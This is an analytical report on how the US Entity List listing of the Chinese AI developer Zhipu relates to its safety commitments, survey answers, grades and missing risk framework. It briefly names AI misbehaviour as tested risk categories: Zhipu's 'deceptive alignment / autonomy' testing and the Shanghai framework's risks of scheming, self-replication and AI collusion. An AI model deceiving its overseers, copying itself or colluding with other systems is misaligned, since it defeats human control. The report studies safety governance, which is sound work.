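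Zhipu's most consistent claim was that a written policy requires it to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the risk level at which its safety framework would bar deployment. It said this each time it answered the survey, whereas OpenAI said each time that it had no such policy. However, Zhipu told the institute in 2025 that it had published a framework and in 2026 that it had not, so outsiders cannot tell what level of risk would trigger a notification. Zhipu presumably meant Chinese authorities, and Chinese law already requires AI providers to report some incidents involving unlawful content.

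The emergency drill is the clearest sign of extra safety work after the listing. In mid-2025 Zhipu reported that it could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and kept government contacts for emergencies. It did not claim at that point to have held a live drill, but it had made that claim by November and repeated it in 2026. A serious drill takes engineers away from other work, but a company can also stage a perfunctory one, and the survey included no questions about the details.

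Zhipu's answers about controlling human-level AI suggest that it did not always complete the survey carefully. In mid-2025 it said it had an internal plan, in November that it was still working on one, and in 2026 that it had one. Different employees may have filled in the forms, or the company may have abandoned one plan and written another. Either way, an answer Zhipu gave only once deserves less trust than one it gave three times.

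Zhipu also said more about its testing in private than it showed the public. In July 2025 it claimed to have trained a model to excel at dangerous tasks in several fields, including biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, as a demanding test of how dangerous the model could become. Reviewers still gave the company an F for risk assessment in that edition because it had published so little about its testing.

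### The grades

Zhipu's overall grade fell sharply after the listing, recovered within five months and then slipped again.

| Edition | Zhipu | Zhipu's rank | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Reviewers | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D (1.11) | 4th of 6 | | | 7 | 42 |
| July 2025 | F (0.62) | 6th of 7 | F (0.37) | | 6 | 33 |
| December 2025 | D (1.12) | 5th of 8 | D (1.02) | D- (0.98) | 8 | 35 |
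| July 2026 | D- (0.88) | 5th of 9 | F (0.47) | D- (0.87) | 7 | 37 |

The July 2025 result is the best evidence here that the listing did some harm. Zhipu's overall score fell by 0.49 points, while the other five companies graded in both editions each gained between 0.21 and 0.78. Its risk assessment score fell from 1.55 to 0.35, which accounts for about two-fifths of the overall loss. That is roughly what one would expect if Zhipu had cut back on testing after losing access to equipment.

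But the index had changed in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute had dropped or merged many indicators and shortened the survey from 85 questions to 34, and two reviewers had left and one had joined. The institute also warned that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower Chinese companies' scores, because it rewarded self-regulation and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. This could explain why Zhipu alone lost ground. The 2024 edition covered no unlisted Chinese company, so there is no way to separate an effect of the listing from an effect of being Chinese.

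The recovery makes the bias explanation more likely. Zhipu gained 0.50 points between July and December 2025 while still on the Entity List. DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, gained 0.65. Two new reviewers had joined the panel, one of them the Beijing researcher Yi Zeng. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers commended practices required by Chinese regulation, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. A fairer view of Chinese rules would help both companies' scores, regardless of any change in their practices.

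Replacing even one reviewer can noticeably change a company's score. In the 2024 edition, at least four people graded each area. If four people grade every area and one of them gives Zhipu an F each time a predecessor would have given it a D, its overall score falls by 0.25 points. Zhipu's score actually fell by 0.24 points between December 2025 and July 2026. Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a change comes from the company and how much from the panel.

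The July 2026 edition kept the 35 earlier indicators and added two, on serious safety incidents and on military uses of AI. The military indicator let reviewers consider the kind of work the US government had accused Zhipu of doing, although the Future of Life Institute notes that the company denies military ties. Both new indicators counted toward the current harms grade, but Zhipu's grade there still rose from D to C-. Its overall score fell because it dropped to an F in risk assessment and governance and from C- to D in information sharing.

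In the same edition, Alibaba scored 0.87, only 0.01 below Zhipu, without answering the survey. Reviewers considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, but this hardly affected the final grade. A company that mainly wanted a better score would have gained more by publishing a safety framework than by answering the survey.

### The superintelligence statement

The statement that Zhang Peng signed in October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not let each developer set its own threshold.

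None of the other eight companies graded in July 2026 had a signatory among its corporate leaders. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but the Future of Life Institute found nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. If signing had carried no risk, more executives would probably have signed, particularly at companies whose leaders often warn about the dangers of AI.

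For Zhang, the risk of signing was mostly commercial. Zhipu competes to build the most capable models, and it sold shares to the public less than three months after he signed. Some investors may have disliked the chief executive's call for a limit on the industry's most ambitious goal, and critics can now accuse him of hypocrisy each time the company releases a stronger model. But his signature does not oblige Zhipu to stop any project. He called for a ban that would bind everyone and that no government had imposed.

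Zhang may have had several motives for signing, and the signature alone does not show which mattered most. He may believe that superintelligence is dangerous. The institute reports that he and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, have spoken of the need to prepare for existential risks, though the company's official communications do not discuss them. He may also have wanted to look responsible to foreigners. Zhipu also has a competitive reason to support a ban, since it would stop the leading American laboratories before a company several months behind them had to give up anything comparable.

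Zhang publicly joined a Western campaign nine months after the United States had called his company a threat to its national security. He probably would not have done so if he saw AI safety as a pretext for holding China back. But the Future of Life Institute was responsible for both the statement and the index, so the survey answers and the signature may reflect a good relationship with one organisation more than a general openness to foreign safety groups.

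### Other foreign initiatives

Zhipu has been less active in schemes run by Western governments. By June 2026 it had taken no public position on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary guidelines that developers can follow to show they comply with EU law. The Future of Life Institute had advised it in December 2025 to consider signing. Zhipu had also not submitted a report to the G7's Hiroshima process, in which developers answer detailed questions about their safety practices and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the replies.

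Neither absence is clear evidence that the listing affected Zhipu's participation. DeepSeek and Alibaba had also stayed out of both, and all three companies are based outside the G7. Meta, which faces no Entity List restrictions, refused to sign the European code. Signing the code also commits a company to much more than answering a survey does, including a detailed report on each model and prompt notice of serious incidents.

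The index does not track summit attendance, so it does not show whether Zhipu took part in the 2025 meetings in Paris and Shanghai or the 2026 meeting in New Delhi. Attendance would add little to the survey record anyway, because sending an executive to a conference is another step that takes little effort.

### Which hypotheses fit

The withdrawal hypothesis fits the evidence least well, because Zhipu accepted the same American organisation's invitation three times after the listing. Taking part required little effort, but it is still informative because a resentful company could easily have ignored the survey.

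Suppose, for illustration, that a company that had turned against Western-led norms would have a 20% chance of replying, and one unaffected by its listing a 75% chance. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a single reply lowers the probability that Zhipu had turned against those norms from 50% to about 21%. Later replies add less evidence, since Zhipu may have replied out of habit.

Partner withdrawal also looks weaker, at least in its broadest form. The institute kept inviting Zhipu, and academics at American universities kept grading it. But the institute is a campaigning non-profit that wants every major developer on its scorecard, so it has unusually strong reasons to stay in touch, and it sends the company nothing more sensitive than a list of questions. A laboratory with secret tests to protect might behave differently. OpenAI named American and British government institutes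 among its outside testers, while the only one Zhipu named was Chinese. This difference would be evidence of partner withdrawal, or of substitution, if Zhipu had worked with foreign testers before the listing and then lost them.

There is otherwise little sign of substitution, because Zhipu did not drop the foreign survey in favour of Chinese schemes.

The evidence on lost resources is mixed. Zhipu's July 2025 grade and its weaker answers in 2026 could mean that it had less to spend on safety, but the timing of the second decline doesn't fit that explanation. Zhipu reported more safety work in late 2025, ten months into the listing, and less in 2026, after its share sale had raised new money. Companies that were not on the Entity List were retreating too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development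 unilaterally. Zhipu's weaker answers in 2026 may owe more to competition across the industry than to US export controls.

The two remaining explanations, reputation-seeking and no effect, are hard to tell apart. Zhipu answered surveys both before and after the listing, as expected if the listing had no effect. Zhang's signature was new and more conspicuous, which somewhat favours reputation-seeking, but the statement did not exist before the listing, so he might have signed it even without the listing. Zhipu had also not published its overdue safety framework by June 2026, though a company eager to repair its image abroad would have had good reason to do so.

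## Which listed and unlisted companies signed

Being on the Entity List did not prevent companies from signing the Chinese commitments, which both listed and unlisted companies joined. No Chinese company is known to have joined the Seoul commitments while it was on the list. This is weak evidence that listing kept companies out, because most unlisted Chinese companies did not join either, and the three that did were all start-ups specialising in language models. Two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, appeared among the Seoul signatories three weeks after the United States listed Zhipu. This counts against a strong deterrent effect on other companies, although it is not publicly known when the two decided to sign.

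### The 17 companies behind the Chinese commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) ends with the legal names of the first 17 companies to sign. The legal names matter because, at the time, an Entity List entry did not automatically cover other companies in the same group. The table gives each signatory's Entity List status on 24 December 2024, the date of the commitments.

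| Group | Company that signed | On the Entity List at signing? | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Huawei Technologies | Yes, since May 2019 | No |
| iFlytek | iFlytek | Yes, since 9 October 2019 | No |
| Megvii | Beijing Megvii Technology | Yes, since 9 October 2019 | No |
| 4Paradigm | Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology | Probably, since 2 March 2023 | No |
| SenseTime | Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology | Beijing company listed on 9 October 2019 | No |
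| 360 | 360 Security Technology | Related company, Qihoo 360, listed in 2020 | No |
| Zhipu | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | No, listed on 16 January 2025 | Signed 21 May 2024 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai Xiyu Technology | No known entry | Added 7 February 2025 |
| 01.AI | Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | No known entry | Added 7 February 2025 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek's Beijing research company | No known entry | No |
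| Alibaba | Alibaba (China) | No known entry | No |
| Baidu | Beijing Baidu Network Technology | No known entry | No |
| ByteDance | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | No known entry | No |
| Ant Group | Ant Technology Group | No known entry | No |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems | No known entry | No |
| China Telecom | China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology | No known entry | No |
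| China Mobile | China Mobile Communications Group | No known entry | No |

Three of the matches are clear. Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd is the name on the pledge and the name that Mondaq (2019), a legal news site, gives for the listed company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) places iFlytek, a speech recognition company, in Hefei and Megvii, known for facial recognition, in Beijing.

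The other three matches are less certain. DIGITIMES, a technology news site, names 4Paradigm Technology among 28 Chinese organisations that BIS added on 2 March 2023. The signatory, Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology, could be the same company under another translation of its name, or a subsidiary. SenseTime's entry gives only a Beijing address, but a Shanghai company signed the pledge. The match is weakest for 360, a security software group, because its name on the pledge differs from that on the Entity List.

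For a question about attitudes, though, the group matters more than the legal entity. SenseTime's managers would care about a US listing even though it named their Beijing company and not the Shanghai one. Counted by group, six of the 17 signatories had a company on the Entity List when they signed and 11 did not. Zhipu, one of the 11, was added 23 days after signing. The figure of 11 is slightly uncertain because a large state-owned group such as China Mobile has many subsidiaries, and BIS could have listed one under an unfamiliar name.

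The six are an imperfect guide to Zhipu's behaviour. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime over human rights rather than military work, accusing them of enabling repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They signed the pledge more than five years later, when any anger at Washington may have faded or become routine. None of the 17 signed in the first months after its listing, when resentment would presumably be greatest.

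The 2019 notice named eight companies, but only these three groups are among the 17 signatories. Hikvision and Dahua, two of the other five, mainly make surveillance cameras and had less reason to join a pledge about testing large models.

Official encouragement is the simplest explanation for why both listed and unlisted companies signed, since the industry ministry backed the pledge. In the announcement published with CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), CAICT says that China had "actively" promoted voluntary safety commitments by its leading AI companies. Listing might even have made a company more willing to sign, because a company cut off from American suppliers depends more on its own government's goodwill. Testing this would require knowing which companies the alliance approached and which refused.

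### The three Chinese names on the Seoul list

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments nearly eight months before the United States added it to the Entity List, and neither MiniMax nor 01.AI was known to be on the list when the British government added their names to the commitments. None of the six groups already on the list signed. Zhipu remained a signatory after its listing, since Concordia AI still counted three Chinese companies in its review of January to March 2025. The British government evidently did not treat the American decision as a reason to remove Zhipu. This is weak evidence against the idea that partners withdraw from listed companies.

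A simple calculation shows how easily chance could produce this pattern. Suppose that the Entity List made no difference and that the three Seoul signatories were a random draw from the 17. The probability that all three would come from the 11 unlisted groups is:

11/17 × 10/16 × 9/15 = 24%

Seoul may have appealed to one kind of company. Concordia AI describes four of the 17 companies (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) as start-ups that build large language models. Three of those four signed at Seoul, and none of the other 13 did.

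| Group within the 17 | Companies in the group | Seoul signatories in the group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, if all six uncertain and clear matches count as listed | 11 | 3 | 24% |
| Unlisted, if only the three clear matches count as listed | 14 | 3 | 54% |
| Language model start-ups | 4 | 3 | 0.6% |

By this test, being a language model start-up explains the Seoul signatures much better than being unlisted does. But the 0.6% figure overstates the case, because one can always find a category that fits after seeing who signed. MiniMax and 01.AI also joined on the same day, perhaps through the same contact, so they may be one event instead of two. Adding Moonshot, a start-up that signed neither pledge, raises the figure to 1.2%.

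A more basic obstacle to measuring the effect of listing is that none of the four start-ups was on the Entity List when it had its first chance to sign at Seoul. Without a listed start-up for comparison, data on these 17 companies cannot show how a listing would have affected a start-up's decision to sign.

Technical ability does not explain who signed, since neither Tencent nor Alibaba did. Singer quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who wrote in November 2024 that Tencent's Hunyuan model was world class by some measures, and describes Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as only slightly behind. A start-up that only builds language models may gain more than a conglomerate from signing alongside OpenAI and Google, and it has fewer other businesses to worry about. But size alone does not keep companies from signing, since Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung all did.

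The large Chinese groups apparently did not object to smaller companies signing either. Alibaba and Tencent had invested in MiniMax, and Tencent and companies in the Alibaba group had invested in Zhipu, according to MLex (2025).

Overseas ambition is a plausible reason for MiniMax to have signed. The company earned more than 70% of its revenue outside China in the first nine months of 2025 (Liao, 2025, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*). Most of those sales came after it signed, but a company building a foreign business would have had reason to think about its image abroad. Overseas ambition explains the other companies' decisions less well. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not sign, while Zhipu, which has a large business serving Chinese public bodies, did.

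The full list of invited companies might settle the matter, but it is not public. Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and that the companies' absence was not necessarily due to a lack of interest. He does not name the companies or explain what stopped them. If the hosts approached only unlisted companies, the absence of Huawei and SenseTime reflects the hosts' choice. If Huawei was invited and declined, that would be some evidence of withdrawal. In either case, Zhipu's listing cannot explain why Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were missing in May 2024, because it came months later.

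### MiniMax and 01.AI

The February 2025 additions are the closest thing to a test of whether Zhipu's listing deterred its peers from signing. The UK government updated its page on the Seoul commitments on 7 February, and MLex reported that the new signatories were MiniMax, 01.AI, the American chip designer Nvidia, and the San Francisco start-up Magic.

The date of the website update does not show when the companies decided to sign. The British technology ministry did not respond to MLex's questions. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, an attendee's account, says that the two Chinese companies signed "this time", but does not say when they had agreed to. Singer wrote on 28 January that more Chinese companies might join in Paris, so the signatures were probably not public by then. Since all four names appeared together shortly before the summit, British officials may have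 gathered them over weeks or months and published them together.

If MiniMax and 01.AI decided to sign after 16 January, they knew that the only Chinese company to sign before them had just gone on the Entity List. That would be good evidence that the listing did not deter them. If they had agreed earlier, they only had to let the plan go ahead after the listing. Three weeks was enough time to ask the British government to leave their names off, but keeping quiet takes less resolve than making a new commitment. The additions therefore rule out a deterrent strong enough to make both companies back out, but not a weaker one that put off others that were still undecided.

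The two companies may also have concluded that Zhipu's case did not apply to them. MLex interpreted the listing as a sign of "the double-edged effect of its closeness to the Chinese government". A start-up without similar ties could reasonably have seen the listing as a penalty for military or state work, and might have signed to set itself apart from Zhipu. If so, any deterrent effect should be greatest among companies with close links to the state, such as China Mobile and China Telecom. Those two did not sign the Seoul commitments after the listing, but they had not signed before it either.

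Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit as Xi Jinping's special representative, and China signed the final statement, though the United States and Britain did not. A Chinese company could therefore join an international pledge that week without appearing to go against its own government. Some of the Chinese delegation nonetheless believed that Washington had long tried to exclude China from AI governance, according to Geopolitechs. Despite resentment of American policy, Chinese institutions and companies evidently still took part in meetings elsewhere.

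Geopolitechs describes the British update as unusually low-key, with no public announcement. Fading interest in the Seoul process is a more likely reason than British officials' awkwardness about welcoming Chinese companies just after an American crackdown, because Nvidia and Magic received the same treatment. Many Chinese attendees thought the Paris summit had moved away from safety towards development and innovation.

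That loss of interest makes it hard to tell whether Zhipu's listing deterred other companies. Of the 16 companies that had signed the Chinese commitments and could have followed Zhipu in signing the Seoul ones, two did and 14 did not. Eight of the 14 had no known Entity List entry, and any company that Zhipu's listing put off is most likely to be among them. However, none of the eight had signed in May 2024 either. Two Chinese and two American companies joined on the same day, and the British government's page records no additions from any country after 7 February 2025. It would have pointed to a problem specific to China if American and European companies had kept signing after Chinese ones stopped.

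Baidu joined a Western-led voluntary initiative in the month after Zhipu's listing, which is another small piece of evidence against a general retreat. At the Paris summit, Baidu and the computer maker Lenovo became founding members of a French-led alliance on the environmental sustainability of AI, together with 35 American and European technology companies. Members did not have to set limits on their models, so Baidu may have objected to the content of the Seoul commitments.

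### Companies that signed one pledge or neither

DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones. In May 2024 it was still little known abroad, which may explain why it was not among the first Seoul signatories. By February 2025 it was famous, and Premier Li Qiang had invited its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the government's draft annual work report. That month the UK government added two of DeepSeek's smaller rivals to the list of Seoul signatories, but not DeepSeek.

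The US committee's vote in 2025 to list DeepSeek does not seem to have changed the company's position. Zhipu's experience had shown that signing the Seoul commitments did not prevent a listing, which may have discouraged companies that might otherwise have signed as an easy way to look responsible and avoid being listed. This would be a subtler form of deterrence, in which companies are not afraid to sign but see less to gain from it. There is no direct evidence that DeepSeek reasoned this way, and it may not have known about the vote until the press reported it.

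Alibaba also signed only the Chinese commitments. It is not known to be on the Entity List, and the Pentagon added it to its separate list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, 16 months after the last additions to the Seoul commitments. Its absence from the Seoul commitments therefore cannot be a reaction to either list.

The comparison also depends on the initiative. The call to prohibit superintelligence shows the opposite pattern from the Seoul list. Zhipu's chief executive signed it, but no one from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).

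Other signatories may have come close to being listed without the public knowing, since the US committee approved more than 100 Chinese companies for listing in addition to DeepSeek. Zhipu is the only one of the 17 signatories known to have been added to the Entity List after signing the Chinese commitments, so it is the only case in which to look for a change in behaviour after a listing.

Moonshot signed neither pledge. Singer describes it as an Alibaba-sponsored start-up whose reasoning model competed with OpenAI's o1 by January 2025, so it was as natural a candidate for Seoul as MiniMax or 01.AI. It was also not among the five companies that later joined the Chinese commitments, even though the industry ministry backed them. Moonshot has no known Entity List entry. If the United States had listed it in 2024, its absence from both pledges would have looked like a clear example of a listed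 company rejecting safety norms.

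## Whether the signatories published risk frameworks

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check, because anyone can see whether the document is public. Zhipu twice told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had published one, then answered in 2026 that it had not. The Entity List is unlikely to be the main reason Zhipu had not published, since Mistral, which signed at Seoul on the same day and was never listed, also had not published a framework by June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published one either, but they had not promised to.

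### Zhipu's conflicting answers

The Future of Life Institute asked Seoul signatories which of four options best described their framework: not published, published with implementation in progress, published and substantially implemented, or published and fully implemented. Zhipu's first answer is in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Its later answers are in the December 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and in the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

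| Edition | Zhipu's answer | The institute's advice to Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Published, implementation in progress | Publish the framework promised at Seoul |
| December 2025 | Published, implementation in progress | Publicise the full framework, including risk areas, mitigations and decision-making |
| July 2026 | No official framework published yet | Publish a full framework and governance structure |

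The Future of Life Institute was also somewhat inconsistent. Its November 2025 table of Seoul signatories listed Zhipu's framework as published, apparently repeating the survey answer, but its reviewers gave the claim little weight. They graded Zhipu F for safety frameworks in July 2025 and D- in December, and Zhipu kept the D- after admitting that it had no framework.

Zhipu may have published a document in 2025 and later withdrawn it, but the institute's staff were looking for public evidence at the time and still advised the company to publish. More probably, whoever filled in the form counted something else as a framework, such as the Chinese commitments or an internal policy. Companies seem to have interpreted the options loosely. xAI also chose "published" in mid-2025, when it had only a document that the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) called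 a draft. Zhipu's answer could also have been deliberately false, but that would have been easy to detect, since the institute publishes the answers and anyone can look for the document.

The 2026 answer is the most credible because it is unflattering and matches the institute's findings. The word "yet" in that answer isn't a promise to publish later, because it was part of the option the institute offered.

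The earlier answers are still some evidence against the withdrawal hypothesis, because Zhipu gave both after the United States had added it to the Entity List. A company that had rejected the Seoul process in anger would have had little reason to claim that it was complying.

### Safety procedures without a framework

Zhipu reported several practices that belong in a safety framework. In late 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it applied the same risk management to models used widely inside the company as to those it released. It also said it restricted staff access to "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals, and kept records of internal use for at least 30 days. Its rule on notifying regulators implies that some level of risk would stop a release, but outsiders cannot tell who decides whether a model has reached that level.

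The lack of a public document also makes it hard to tell whether Zhipu has lowered its standards. For example, Zhipu's account of how it tested models by training them to excel at dangerous tasks shrank from one survey to the next:

- In mid-2025 it reported tests in five fields: biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics.
- In late 2025 it said it had tested at least three fields but named only one, "deceptive alignment / autonomy". This covers models that hide their real aims or act without supervision.
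- In 2026 it said it had tested no more than two fields, and again named only that one.

By 2026, Zhipu no longer claimed to have done this kind of testing for biological weapons. It might have cut the testing, or it might have filled out the form carelessly again. If Zhipu had published a framework listing the tests it meant to run, readers could have compared that list with its later answers.

This kind of test is particularly relevant to a company that releases its models' weights, because an attacker can download the model and do the same training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had skipped the test for its closed GPT-5.5 model but had run it in biology and cybersecurity for its open-weight gpt-oss model. Zhipu routinely publishes its models' weights, but its reported tests had moved away from biology and cybersecurity.

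### Signatories that were never listed

Mistral is the best comparison for Zhipu's missed deadline, since it had as long to write a framework. It also faces more regulatory pressure at home and has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its leaders are much more dismissive of extreme risks than Zhipu's. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about such risks are often "distraction tactics", whereas Zhipu's chief executive signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Neither company had published a framework by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Zhipu's case suggests that a company may not publish a framework even if its leaders take extreme risks seriously.

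There is less evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. That would include MiniMax and 01.AI, although the article names neither. The finding also covers the commitments as a whole, so a company could have published a framework and still fallen short. Both companies joined only days before the Paris summit, so whether they had published frameworks by February 2025 is weak evidence of what Zhipu would have done without a listing. If they still had no framework in 2026, that would be better evidence, because they had had more than a year to publish one.

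DeepSeek and Alibaba broke no promise by not having their own risk frameworks, but they show that lacking one is normal for large Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the three Chinese companies it graded in 2026 had a framework of its own, and it gave all three identically worded advice on the subject.

### The companies that did publish

The other five companies in the 2026 index had published frameworks, and all five are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. These frameworks show what Zhipu's would have needed to contain, and some quantify the harm that the companies that wrote them are trying to prevent.

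| Company | Latest framework | Harm it is meant to prevent | What happened to the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two documents, March and April 2026 | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage, among other harms | Replaced a unilateral commitment with recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards in response to competitors' releases |
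| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | "Severe harm", with no figure | Dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions |
| Meta | April 2026 | Catastrophic outcomes described for each type of risk | Weakened its pause commitments |
| xAI | August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision |

The last column matters because the Seoul stopping rule applies regardless of what a company's competitors do. Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is the clearest retreat from that principle. The policy had committed the company to pause alone if necessary, but now commits it only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer told the institute that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

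OpenAI's exception allows it to adjust its safeguards when another company has released a comparably risky model, but only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its protections remain stronger than the other company's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions, and its leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety.

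The American companies have therefore kept their promise to publish much better than their promise to stop. Publication is still valuable, since the reviewers could identify the weakened pledges only because the companies had published both the old and new versions. Zhipu's policy has no earlier version, so nobody can tell whether its pledges have been weakened in the same way.

American companies also have a legal reason to publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write a framework, follow it and post it prominently on their websites. The Future of Life Institute linked the latest new and updated frameworks to approaching American and European compliance deadlines. The gap between Zhipu and the American companies may therefore have more to do with where they are based than with how seriously they took the Seoul commitments.

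### What the comparison implies about the listing

Unlisted companies in China and France also published no risk framework, so Zhipu's Entity List listing is not needed to explain why it published none. Suppose, for illustration, that a listing would make a Chinese developer certain not to publish, and that an unlisted developer would fail to publish 90% of the time. Zhipu's failure to publish would then be only about 1.1 times as likely if the listing mattered as if it did not. If the probability that the listing mattered was 50% beforehand, the failure would raise it to about 53%.

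The timing supports the same conclusion. Zhipu had almost eight months to work on its framework before the listing, and another 25 days between the listing and the deadline. A company on course to meet the deadline should have had a nearly finished draft when it was listed. The listing might have delayed final approval by a few weeks, as managers dealt with suppliers and lawyers, but it doesn't easily explain why there was still no framework 16 months later.

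The listing also didn't create a practical obstacle, since a company can post a policy on its website without any American product. Losing computing power could explain less testing, but writing down thresholds and assigning responsibility for them mainly takes the time of a few employees and their managers. Zhipu could surely have paid for that time, especially after its share sale.

The listing may still have reduced Zhipu's motivation to publish a framework, since signing at Seoul had not kept it off the Entity List, but there is no direct evidence of this. The unlisted companies' behaviour suggests a simpler explanation, that developers often neglect to publish a framework when they have no legal duty to do so and face no penalty for breaking their promise.

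### The Shanghai framework

Chinese institutions have produced a detailed framework, but its authors do not include any of the companies that signed at Seoul. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Concordia AI describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. It covers how to identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and who should be responsible for them. There are seven risk areas:

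- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical dangers
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI without effective human control
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of its own goals
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines
- collusion between AI systems

The first three risks mainly concern people misusing a model, and the other four concern a loss of human control. The leading American companies track similar risks, although they vary in how much weight they give to manipulation and deception. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw the laboratory's work as evidence of convergence with American and British practice, in both the risks studied and the methods.

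The framework grew out of what Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, calls the "45-degree law", the idea that progress should follow the diagonal on a graph of AI capability against safety, so that safety keeps pace. When he presented the idea in 2024, Zhou proposed yellow lines to give early warning and red lines to mark what is unacceptable. A developer using the framework compares a model's test results with both lines in each risk area to place the model in one of three zones.

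| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but short of the red line | Strengthen safeguards and control how the model is released |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

A model can be in different zones for different risks. If it were yellow for biology but green for every other risk, such as cyberattacks, the developer would still need stronger safeguards against biological misuse.

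The analysis also covers where and how people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model might be able to correct mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure. If only a few vetted scientists use it on a monitored system, an attacker has little opportunity to exploit that ability. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can use the model and nobody can monitor them. A developer could therefore reasonably restrict a model to a controlled service when releasing it openly would be too risky.

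The yellow zone could be disruptive for Zhipu, because controlled release is hard to reconcile with open weights. To follow the framework, Zhipu might have to delay publishing the weights of a yellow-zone model or sell access only through its own service. The red zone closely resembles the Seoul stopping rule, which the Chinese commitments omit.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also tested 18 models against the framework's warning indicators and red lines. But the framework is a guideline that no developer has to follow. Zhipu could have met much of its Seoul obligation by adopting it, perhaps with changes. Its answer in 2026 implies that it had not adopted the framework.

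Zhipu also ignored the Chinese framework, which counts against the substitution hypothesis. If the company objected to the Seoul framework requirement because of its Western origins, it could have adopted the Chinese alternative from July 2025 without any contact with a foreign government. That framework was written in Chinese institutions and presented at a conference that the Chinese premier opened. Resentment of the United States would not explain why Zhipu ignored it, but reluctance to accept binding limits, or lack of interest in the paperwork, would explain why the company ignored both.

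In the preface to its January 2026 research report, CAICT wrote that industry urgently needed a comprehensive and systematic framework to guide its work on AI safety. CAICT evidently did not think the Shanghai framework was enough for companies.

### What companies disclosed to CAICT

The summaries CAICT posted in July 2025, based on disclosures by 18 companies, are a weak substitute for safety frameworks. The commitments they cover do not require a company to set a threshold for severe risk, so a company could report fully on its implementation without saying what would stop a release. The summaries are also too generic to show how Zhipu's safety work differed from Alibaba's or DeepSeek's, or whether it changed after January 2025.

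To judge Zhipu from such a disclosure, a reader would need to know who leads its safety work, what risk baseline it has set, which tests it ran on a particular model, and what it did about the results. Zhipu has given the Future of Life Institute some of this information, including the size of its safety teams and the fields in which it tested for dangerous abilities. So the foreign survey, despite its contradictions, is more informative about Zhipu than CAICT's summaries are.

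There may be good reasons for the lack of detail. Companies may give CAICT more than it publishes, and some test results would help attackers. Grouping the practices of many companies also lets CAICT encourage the slower ones without embarrassing them. But CnAISDA's members accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders" in their revised commitments. Customers and foreign researchers can't exercise much oversight with summaries this general.

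Most of the signatories responded to CAICT's request for disclosures within a few months, including some that had been on the Entity List for years and some that had never been on it. The request, from a body under the industry ministry, seems to have produced quicker results than the Seoul deadline did, although CAICT asked for much less.

### Whether regulation makes a framework unnecessary

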